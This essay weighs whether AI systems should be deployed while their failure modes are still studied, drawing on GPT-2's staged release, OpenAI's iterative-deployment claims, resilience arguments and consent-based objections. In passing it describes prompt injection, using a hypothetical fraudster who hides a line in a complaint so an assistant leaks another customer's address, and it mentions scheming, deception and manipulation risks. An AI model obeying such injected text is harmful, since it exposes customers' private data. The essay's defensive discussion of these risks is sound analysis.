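# Deploying AI systems while their failure modes are still being studied

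## What deployment, research and "finished" mean in this question

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions, write software and carry out errands online, and many people now rely on them at work. Researchers are still finding out how these systems go wrong, partly because of how developers make them. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line and can, at least in principle, read it to find a fault. Developers of modern AI instead train a model by running enormous numbers of examples through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit. Nobody has written down how the model will respond to a sentence it has never processed, so researchers have to run experiments to find out.

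Some people think experiments on an AI system must come before its deployment, while others think the two can happen at the same time. A fair amount of this disagreement depends on what "deployed" and "finished" mean.

### The basic terms

One example will do for all of them. A company that sells kitchen appliances wants an AI assistant to answer its customers' letters.

**Production deployment** means putting an AI system to work for real users rather than running it in a test. The appliance company has done this once a customer who writes about a broken kettle gets a reply that the assistant wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines deployment similarly. It also separates the model, the trained core (such as GPT-5), from the system (such as ChatGPT), which adds filters, a chat window, links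 to other software and the like. The difference matters when something breaks, because the assistant may quote a wrong price through a fault in the model or because somebody connected it to last year's price list.

**Internal deployment** is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, before or without public release. For example, the assistant's developer might have its own support staff use it to draft replies for six months before any appliance company can buy it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development, in which a tool exists but does no work yet. It can be unclear who counts as inside the company. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) covering "internal deployment" of a model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's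 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the safety case leaves open whether this includes the rest of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

A **failure mode** is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong, together with its causes and conditions. One letter that promises a refund the company does not offer is an incident. If the assistant promises that refund whenever a customer quotes an out-of-date policy, the pattern is a failure mode, and the company can now test for it. An agent here is a system that plans and uses software tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in AI agents, separates harmful actions, such as using a tool unsafely, from text that is itself harmful.

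A **threat model** describes who or what could cause harm through a system, how, and with what result. In the case of the letters, a fraudster might send in a complaint with a hidden line telling the assistant to include another customer's address. If the assistant obeys, the fraudster learns where that customer lives. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an AI system wrongly obeys text in the material it reads as an instruction. Large developers also use threat models for larger-scale harms, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as common ones.

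**Pre-release testing** covers all evaluation of a model before outsiders can use it, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer might run ten thousand old letters through the assistant, compare its replies with what human clerks wrote, and pay a few people to try to trick it.

**Post-release monitoring** means systematically observing a system in use to find and correct failures. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it draws on data about where firms have integrated a model and how they use it, data from within particular applications, and data about impacts and incidents. In the example, these could be a list of the departments that run the assistant, the share of its drafts that clerks rewrite, and a file of complaints.

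Such monitoring can reveal that something is wrong long before anyone knows why. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' reports, found that isolating the root cause was among the most frequently reported difficulties. A company may see complaints double in March without knowing whether the cause is the model, the price list or a new form on its website. At that point it has observed a symptom but has not yet identified a failure mode.

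### Deployment comes in degrees

Deployment has degrees, though people often argue about it as if it were all or nothing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own service, available to other programs over the internet, downloadable, and fully open. Access is only one of at least four aspects of deployment that vary independently.

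Deployments differ most obviously in their number of users. An assistant that answers fifty letters a week will receive fewer unusual cases than one that answers fifty thousand, and a flaw in it will affect fewer people.

Permissions are what the system can do without asking. The assistant may draft a reply for a clerk to send, send the reply itself, or send it and pay the refund. Internal deployment is a poor indicator of caution here. Kwon and Casper note that AI companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to change experimental code or start training runs. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, likewise treat safeguards, permissions and privileged access as features that can distinguish internal systems from their public counterparts. An internal system used by two hundred employees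 may therefore be able to do more than a public chatbot with millions of users.

Even with the same users and permissions, tasks differ in how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong answer about opening hours costs a customer a bus fare, while a wrong answer about whether a recalled oven is safe to switch on could injure someone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agents' failures on four criteria: how many people the harm could reach, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could have spotted the problem before the harm occurred. The ratings are judgements that the paper describes as illustrative, but the criteria are sensible.

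The last question is whether the developer can withdraw access. A company can quickly switch off the assistant if it hosts it on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights for download. Bengio and colleagues observe that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual abusers, but anyone who kept a copy still has it. Withdrawing access also does not undo what the assistant has already done, such as sending letters.

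### Three meanings of "finished"

"Wait until the research is finished" could be any of three different demands, and the length of the wait would differ enormously between them.

On the strictest reading, research is finished when researchers know every failure mode. That may be a reasonable requirement for a narrow program, but a general-purpose system will probably never meet it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. A letterbox is one example, since customers can write anything. Anyone who insists on this reading is in effect asking for a permanent ban, and it would be clearer to argue for the ban directly.

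Under a more modest reading, the serious failures must be bounded, meaning that unknown faults may remain but somebody can show how much damage they could do. Suppose the assistant can pay refunds of at most £50 per letter. The company then does not need a complete theory of why the assistant might pay a refund wrongly. It does need a daily limit as well, because at 10,000 letters a day it could still lose £500,000 a day. A bound also depends on the threat model behind it, and covers only the routes to harm that somebody thought of. A cap on refunds, for example, does nothing to prevent leaked addresses.

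The remaining reading is procedural. Research is finished, for now and for this use, when the system meets a standard stated in advance. Many AI companies publish frameworks that contain if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the developer commits to adding stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. Such a standard is very useful because a system can pass or fail it, but whether passing means much depends on who wrote the standard and who checks. Their report also finds that company frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power, and that there is no established way to validate a developer's own judgement of acceptable risk before release.

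So two people can disagree about whether the research on a system is finished and both be right, if one means that surprises remain and the other means that the system passed its tests. Research is also finished only for a particular version of a system. If the developer retrains the model in June, the result from May is evidence about a slightly different model.

### Exclusive, compatible, complementary

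The phrase "side by side" is also unclear. Two activities are *exclusive* if one rules out the other, *compatible* if both can go on together, and *complementary* if each makes the other more valuable.

Deployment and safety research are compatible, at least in general, since both are going on now. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the much stronger claim that they are complementary: if AI progress is a continuous series of steps, as the company believes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." For that to be true, the use has to feed the research, and often nobody has arranged for it to. For example, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for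 surveillance after deployment. Doctors can use the other tools while researchers study clinical AI, without any plan for that use to inform the research.

Economists have an exact version of the idea that helps here. Write V for the overall value of each arrangement. Deployment and research are complementary if

V(both) − V(research alone) > V(deployment alone) − V(neither).

The inequality means that deploying adds more when research is going on than when it is not. Rearranging its terms shows that research also adds more when the system is in use. We can't tell whether the inequality holds just from the fact that doing both is possible.

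The inequality also doesn't settle what to do. Suppose deploying a system without research leaves everyone 10 points worse off than doing neither, and deploying it alongside research leaves them 4 points worse off than research alone. The two activities are complements, since −4 is greater than −10, but the best choice is still research alone. Research can be worth more after a bad release because there is more to repair. An advocate of deploying now therefore has to show that the gain from deploying alongside research is positive, as well as larger than the gain from deploying without it.

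### Three positions and three examples

Supporters of *research first* think developers should not put a system to real work until research into its failures has reached an agreed end point. Supporters of *both at once* think developers should deploy and study systems at the same time, because real use reveals failures and remedies that the laboratory would miss. This is the reasoning behind the company policy known as iterative deployment. Supporters of *staged release with conditions* think developers should widen access in steps, and take each step only if the evidence from the last one meets conditions they set beforehand.

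OpenAI used staged release for GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing it in four sizes over the course of 2019, smallest first, because it feared malicious uses. Without conditions, staged release is just slower deployment, and with very demanding ones it comes close to research first. The positions also don't correspond exactly to the three relations. Someone can accept that researchers learn a lot from use and still want research first, because they think learning that way does too much harm.

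How far the positions disagree depends on the system. A spelling assistant that underlines doubtful words may have a hundred million users, but it has almost no permissions, since the writer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and its mistakes are usually trivial. Its maker can withdraw a bad version with an update. Because the design largely limits the harm, nobody needs a catalogue of its failure modes before release. Deployment and research are clearly compatible here, but they are complementary only if the maker learns from use, for instance by studying which suggestions people reject. Its release would be acceptable under all three positions, perhaps with an extra check of how it handles drug names in prescriptions.

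The two sides have a real disagreement over an agent that can pay bills from a bank account. It may have only one user, but its permissions are large, and it scores badly by the criteria in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*: it acts alone, a wrong payment can look like any other, and the money may not be recoverable. A small error can also spread, because the agent may act on its own false statement and build later steps on the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents work in surroundings that change unpredictably, even within one session, so a clean test result is soon out of date. However, the owner can cut off access at once, and the permissions are easy to divide, which suits staged release. The agent might begin by reading statements, then propose payments for approval, and later pay known suppliers up to a fixed sum. A supporter of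 doing research first would ask what evidence justifies each step, and in particular whether anyone has dealt with invoices that contain hidden instructions.

When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it does not know who the users are, what permissions they will give the model or what tasks they will set. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. The developer also cannot restrict access or monitor use, and other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. It therefore loses most of its post-release monitoring, on which "both at once" depends heavily.

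Research continues after a model's weights are published, and some of it gets easier. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can audit a published model, and that some work on a model's inner workings requires direct access to the weights. But publication leaves little room for studies whose results were supposed to decide whether to publish. A developer can still release a model in stages, but the earlier stages all have to come before the weights are published, through hosted access, outside auditors or weaker versions. This may hardly matter for a model too weak to be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits of openness may then outweigh the added risk. For a highly capable open model, Tse and colleagues want pre-release tests to trigger a warning at a lower level of capability than they would for a closed one.

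## The argument for deploying and studying at the same time

People who want developers to deploy AI systems and study them at the same time usually start from the thought that a laboratory is a poor copy of the world. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Some failure modes show themselves only in use.
2. The people who deploy a system notice those failures and act on them.
3. The harm in the meantime is limited and reversible.
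4. What people learn from one system carries over to later ones.
5. Deployment does not crowd out the research.

If all five premises are true, a developer that waits gives up lessons it could not learn any other way and prevents only small, repairable harms. The premises are almost entirely claims about facts, so evidence could disprove any of them.

### What would refute each premise

The claim that some failures appear only in use is nearly impossible to refute, since a single example makes it true. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that such failures are common and serious. A critic could refute that by examining the failures of, say, fifty deployed systems and showing that ordinary pre-release testing would have caught nearly all the serious ones. The argument also requires that deployment reveal the failures that tests miss. In a story about OpenAI's decision to downgrade deception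 in its safety framework, an anonymous outside researcher told Fortune (2025) that the risk of persuasion and manipulation is difficult to evaluate before deployment. It may be just as difficult to detect afterwards, because people rarely report that a chatbot has persuaded them of something false.

The argument assumes that deployers notice failures and act on them. This is false wherever they keep no records, or keep them but leave known faults in place. Dolin and colleagues describe a shortage of surveillance plans, which is a bad sign, at least for medicine.

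The premise about harm rests partly on facts about how much harm a system does and whether anyone can repair it. One large permanent loss would refute the premise for systems of that kind. The premise also depends on a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable, especially when the harm falls on people who never chose the system, such as a customer whose address leaks because a shop installed an assistant.

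Nobody can fully check whether lessons from earlier AI systems apply to later ones until the later systems exist. Evidence that they don't apply would be a safeguard that worked on one model and failed on its successor, or serious failures in a new model that had no precedent in older ones.

Nobody can observe the research a company would have done if it had released nothing, so anyone assessing the claim about crowding out can only look for signs, such as staff or computing power moving from research to products. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's team for long-term risks said the team never received the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it. That is also a bad sign, but it doesn't show that product releases were the reason.

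Several of the premises also depend on one another, so much of the benefit can be lost over the sequence. Suppose users encounter 100 faults that the tests missed. The company notices 60 of them and fixes 30, and 10 of those fixes are still relevant to next year's model. The 30 fixes help current users, but only 10 make later systems safer, and users were exposed to all 100 faults.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

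The staged release of GPT-2, described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), is an early example of this approach. The model could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, which was impressive in 2019. Versions with more parameters (the model's weights) tended to write more coherently. OpenAI feared malicious uses including fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media.

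| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, and a standard agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | About 1.5 billion | An updated report |

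Between these steps, OpenAI and four outside partners studied what the model might do. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed its writing, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise the model's text.

In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects a human and a model working together. OpenAI thought a useful detector of generated text might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, while existing methods were accurate in the low to mid 90s. If a forum's detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts, it would flag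 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

OpenAI also watched public forums for people planning to misuse the model. It found some discussion, mainly among people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that a government or a sophisticated criminal group would be much harder to observe. When it published the largest version, OpenAI said it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

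GPT-2 is weaker support for the five premises than it might seem. The credibility and detection results came from experiments, and OpenAI's partners could study the full-size model before its publication. Much of this research therefore did not depend on public use. Public use added some evidence that few people were misusing the smaller versions, along with examples of useful applications, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar.

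OpenAI also couldn't reverse a release, because anyone could download each version. It could only decline to release the next one. In August it said that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plan to publish the largest version, but it gave no threshold. Meanwhile, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, which made withholding it less and less useful.

Later experience showed other problems with staged release. Solaiman notes that Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 through hosted access only, and the weights leaked 12 days later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, warns that a staged release may not reveal every use. It suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing it after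 an unflattering result.

Many critics at the time thought OpenAI was being too cautious. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that withholding the model endangered the open publication that language research relied on. On that view, releasing a model can help research by giving outsiders something to study.

### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

By 2022 OpenAI was claiming that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways in which AI might progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any mental task about as well as a person. In a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly transforms everything, and developers can practise for that moment only by treating weak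 systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI's argument for deployment is based on a continuous world, in which each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

Continuity is a reason to expect lessons to carry over, but deployers could still miss failures, and the harm could still be large. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and says it may have to limit some later systems to trusted users. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people use the technology. Both benefits could favour deployment even if developers learned very little from it.

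OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to the discontinuous view. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, disputed this in March 2025. According to Nolan, he said the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He appears to be right about the history. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that OpenAI was using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is close to a definition of iterative deployment.

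Brundage also complains that the new account shifts the burden of proof. He thought it treated concerns as alarmist and demanded "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them. This matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a model's tests neither reveal a serious danger nor rule one out. The developer would release the model if critics had to prove danger, but not if the developer had to prove safety. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay whose author does not speak for the whole institute, similarly objects that OpenAI passes over well-known arguments for danger while relying on its own unproven assumption that more intelligent AI will help to make AI safe.

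The statement isn't quite as one-sided as Brundage suggests, since it also says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. There is also some reason not to act on every warning. Jack Clark, another co-author of the 2019 report, later wrote that people have a poor record of predicting when AI risks will arrive and how severe they will be (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog). But that record is as much a reason to doubt forecasts that a release will be harmless.

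OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on Brundage's criticism. Its practice has since moved towards his side of the argument, and towards rules that require developers to justify going ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and requiring a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next.

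Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a more practical problem. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often and change little each time. If the appliance company changes only its assistant's refund rule and complaints double, it knows where to look first, but it can learn very little from the complaints if it installs a new model, connects new software and rewrites the instructions in the same week. The four versions of GPT-2 came reasonably close to Trager's condition, since they were variants of one model and each was two to three times the size of the last. He doubted that OpenAI's newer systems would differ so little from one another. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that future systems could bring further jumps in capability, as Kumari reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows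 signs of self-improvement*.

Some people accept OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment without accepting the theory behind it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that making models available is helpful for now, with proper precautions, but thinks iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He would also let developers move faster with models they host themselves, because they have better options if something goes wrong.

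### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, and that its effects on the economy will take decades to arrive. They think methods that try to establish risks in advance suit AI poorly, because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment.

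Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarise the employee's public profiles, then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no way to distinguish an email for marketing from one for fraud. Testing the model more thoroughly would not help much, since the harm comes from how the criminal combines the outputs. They therefore look mainly to email filters, safer browsers and staff training for defence.

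They call the general strategy resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups: protecting institutions such as the free press; building technical expertise and research; preparing specific defences such as early-warning systems and compulsory reporting of harmful events; and spreading AI widely through competition and open models. They recommend the last group cautiously, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control if they are wrong about AI's future.

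This argument depends less on each developer learning how to fix its next model, since a better email filter works against fraudulent messages whether a person or any model wrote them. It still depends on harm staying limited. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will, partly because organisations will demand reliable performance on less critical tasks before trusting a system with consequential ones. They also describe how learning from use went badly with social media's recommendation algorithms. Researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. People may learn very little from years of using a product if nobody can trace harms to it.

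A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute concedes that attackers do not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. It also accepts that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but argues that the benefit would last only months because open models follow closely behind. It acknowledges that governments have so far done little to build resilience, which weakens the case for deploying now because defences cannot limit harm until they are built.

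### Limited use under supervision

Engineers who put AI systems to work make the more modest argument that an organisation can responsibly use a system on a small scale while researchers are still working out its threat models. The Austin ML Journal Club, a reading group, discussed the essay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and welcomed it for confirming what many of its members felt, that thoughtful deployment and institutional safeguards are among the most pressing issues. One reading group is weak evidence of what engineers in general think, but the reasoning is good however many people share it.

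The safeguards are mostly old ideas from computer security and engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor list several of them. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, have it pass uncertain cases to a person, and add a circuit breaker that stops it when some measure crosses a limit.

Suppose the appliance company's assistant can read only the letter it is answering and the current price list. It writes drafts, and a clerk sends them. A fraudster tries to get another customer's address by prompt injection. The company and researchers may not know how many wordings of that trick would fool the assistant, but it has no access to other customers' addresses. The failure mode still exists, but the company has prevented one of its worst results without waiting for anyone to understand it.

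The argument is convincing as long as the limits work in practice. A clerk who approves 400 drafts a day may stop reading them, and then the drafts go out unchecked. Removing the clerk would also save money, and Narayanan and Kapoor call handing over larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation". The argument for deploying a supervised assistant doesn't justify removing the supervision a year later, or publishing a powerful model's weights, after which the developer can't impose any limits.

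### Who benefits from the argument

OpenAI makes its money from deployed models, so it has an obvious interest in believing that deployment is good for safety. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in Fortune whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues" when it downgraded deception as a risk. California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit over OpenAI's rogue agents that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz regards iterative deployment as primarily a business decision, and he considers it a coincidence that safety currently favors it too.

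None of this makes the argument unsound. Whether some failures appear only in use doesn't depend on who profits from saying so, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who work at a university, defend much the same view. The profit motive matters more where the evidence comes mainly from the company. Outsiders can find new failures in a public chatbot, but they can't easily see which reports its developer ignored or how many researchers it moved to product work. On those points, a developer's own account deserves less weight than an independent one. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to some of its internal models, monitoring systems and staff. The evaluators could provide an independent account if they are free to publish what they find.

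## The argument against deploying immature systems

People who think developers deploy AI systems too early make two arguments. The first is that a product should work before anyone depends on it. The second is that a company that releases a system to find out how it fails is experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. Either objection can apply without the other. A benefits calculator that gets its sums wrong is unfit for use even if everyone affected agreed to the trial, and a chatbot that turns out to work very well may still have been tested on people without their consent.

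### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that even AI's critics tend to assume that it works. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. People's income, health and liberty already depend on AI systems.
2. Many of those systems do not do what their sellers claim.
3. Ordinary checks before release would have revealed much of this.
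4. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

They conclude that developers should have to assess whether a system works, and be open about its limits, before mass deployment.

Their evidence comes from a database of more than 800 AI controversies that journalists helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. In Michigan, the MiDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and the state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure.

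In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in 58,459 English tests taken by international students. It classified 58% of the tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests classified as invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were misclassified.

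Raji and colleagues sort such failures into four groups, and only one, deployment failures, clearly supports the idea that use reveals what testing misses. Some tasks are impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face, and nobody needs to deploy a system to learn that. Developers can look in advance for engineering failures, such as bad data and missing safety features. Communication failures happen when a seller exaggerates what a product can do, which is also avoidable before the sale. In one deployment failure, police in Las Vegas ran almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches on images unsuitable for the software. A designer might not have predicted that, although a pilot with a few officers could have revealed it.

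Journalists recorded these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of all AI systems fail. The cases are also old, and most involve narrow tools that score, match or predict. It is much harder to claim that a modern chatbot has no benefits than to claim this of such tools. Raji and colleagues described fears of losing control of AI as extremely premature, a view that the incidents of 2026 have made harder to defend.

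In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter after a series of safety incidents, which researchers blamed on weak testing and containment of advanced systems. According to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun declined to sign because he thinks the incidents mainly show engineering mistakes, not a threat to humanity's existence. If he is right, the incidents still support the fitness argument's case for better engineering before deployment.

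### Product law and the cost of waiting

One reply is that existing law already deals with bad products one use at a time. This approach suits general-purpose AI, which has no single intended use. A chatbot may be good enough to draft an appliance company's letters but not nearly good enough to set someone's medical benefits, so a single verdict on whether it "works" would not mean much.

Most of this reply comes from Raji and colleagues, who want regulators to use the laws they already have. As they described American law in 2022, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving intent to deceive. It can also act against practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. Other agencies can recall dangerous products. A seller who knows what a buyer needs a product for,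 and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement, gives an implied warranty that the product is fit for that purpose.

Most of these remedies arrive after the harm, and some don't reach the people harmed. Warranty law mainly protects buyers, but the disabled people who lost money because of the formula Idaho used had not bought it. A person injured by a defective product can sue its maker without having bought it, but Raji and colleagues noted that defective software had never led to a product-liability verdict. The law may have changed since then.

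The reply is weakest where money could not repair the harm. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume that somebody can pay for the damage afterwards. Nobody could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the piece calls for licensing and independent testing before deployment. This is a good argument about systems that could cause a catastrophe, but it does not show that a letter-writing assistant needs a licence.

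Another reply is that waiting has costs too. If a system works, every month of delay deprives people of its benefits. Let p be the chance that it works, b its monthly benefit if it does, and h its monthly harm if it doesn't. While the tests run, releasing it is better than waiting only if

p × b > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h / (b + h).

A benefits office might consider a system that would do 10 points of good a month if it works, by paying people sooner, and 30 points of harm if it doesn't, by wrongly cutting them off. The office should wait unless it is more than 75% confident that the system works. If the harm were only 2 points, 17% confidence would be enough. It is therefore sensible to require evidence that a system works before using it for benefits, but excessive to require it for spelling suggestions, where mistakes do less harm.

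The sum assumes that the office will withdraw a bad system once the results arrive. Raji and colleagues give two examples in which the results made little difference. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Indiana's governor persisted with an automated welfare system, bought under a $1.4 billion contract, although denials of applications rose by 54%. If institutions behave like this, the harm from an early release continues long after the test ends, and the case for waiting is stronger than the sum suggests.

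The sum also doesn't account for who receives the points. The office may save money while claimants, who never agreed to this, suffer the consequences of the errors.

### Experiments on users and bystanders

Another argument against deploying immature systems concerns consent. Doctors may not test a drug on patients without telling them, even if the results would help many others. If a company releases an AI system partly to learn how it fails, the system's users and everyone else it affects appear to be in the same position as those patients.

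The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has set out detailed conditions under which such an experiment would be acceptable. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, met this definition, but a bridge of a known design does not. Releasing such a technology is therefore an experiment whether or not the company intends to learn anything. Refusing to collect data doesn't answer the objection, because people would face the same risks and nobody would learn from the release.

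Van de Poel begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: while a technology is new, people can change it but don't know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it is often too entrenched to change. Better prediction helps, but surprises remain. Van de Poel therefore favours introducing technologies gradually rather than doing the research first. He adapts the conditions for their introduction from codes for medical research, and these conditions derive from four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly.

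The table applies his 16 conditions to a typical consumer chatbot, which its developer hosts and offers to anyone. The verdicts are rough because products differ.

| Condition | Does the chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable means of learning the risks and benefits remains | Partly. Developers test first, but could usually learn more from longer tests and small trials. |
| 2. Someone monitors data and risks while respecting privacy | Partly. The developer can study conversations, at some cost to privacy, but rarely sees what users do with the answers. |
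| 3. Someone is able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment | Partly. The developer can switch the chatbot off, but may not want to. |
| 4. The experimenters contain risks as far as reasonably possible | Partly. Filters block some dangerous answers, but nobody can recall an answer that a user has copied. |
| 5. They scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more | It depends. A release in steps meets this, and a worldwide launch in one day does not. |
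| 6. The set-up is flexible and avoids lock-in | Partly. One user can change chatbots in a minute, but a school that has rebuilt its courses around one cannot. |
| 7. The experiment does not undermine resilience | Unclear. Workers may lose skills that they would need if the chatbot failed. |
| 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits | Yes. Many people already find chatbots useful. |
| 9. Responsibilities are clear | No. The developer, a business using the model and the user can each blame the others. |
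| 10. The subjects know about the experiment | Partly. Users may see a warning about mistakes, but bystanders do not. |
| 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it | Generally not in the United States. |
| 12. The subjects can influence it | Barely. Users can rate answers, but have no say over when a model launches. |
| 13. The subjects can withdraw | Users can. Bystanders cannot. |
| 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or particularly benefit | Partly at best. The developer often doesn't know which users are children or in distress. |
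| 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Unclear. Someone who loses money to a chatbot-written scam may never have used a chatbot. |
| 16. Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | Partly. Users can correct many mistakes, but a victim of a serious one may have to sue. |

The chatbot clearly meets only the condition about expected benefits. It does worst on clear responsibility, democratic approval and influence for the people affected. On approval, the *Common Dreams* piece criticizes the United States for having no system for licensing frontier AI or independently testing it before deployment. The safety commitments that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 are voluntary. China requires some generative AI services to undergo security assessments, according to an opinion piece in Observer, but the approval comes from a state that does not hold competitive national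 elections.

### Whether monitoring is enough

One reply to the consent argument is that nobody gives fully informed consent to any product. People buy cars without understanding brakes, for example. Van de Poel largely accepts this, and also argues that individual consent is the wrong test for a new technology. Requiring it would give everyone affected a veto, however large the benefits to others. Some of the risks are also unknown, so the information people would need to consent doesn't exist yet. He replaces individual consent with conditions 10 to 13, which combine information, a right to leave, collective approval and some influence over the experiment.

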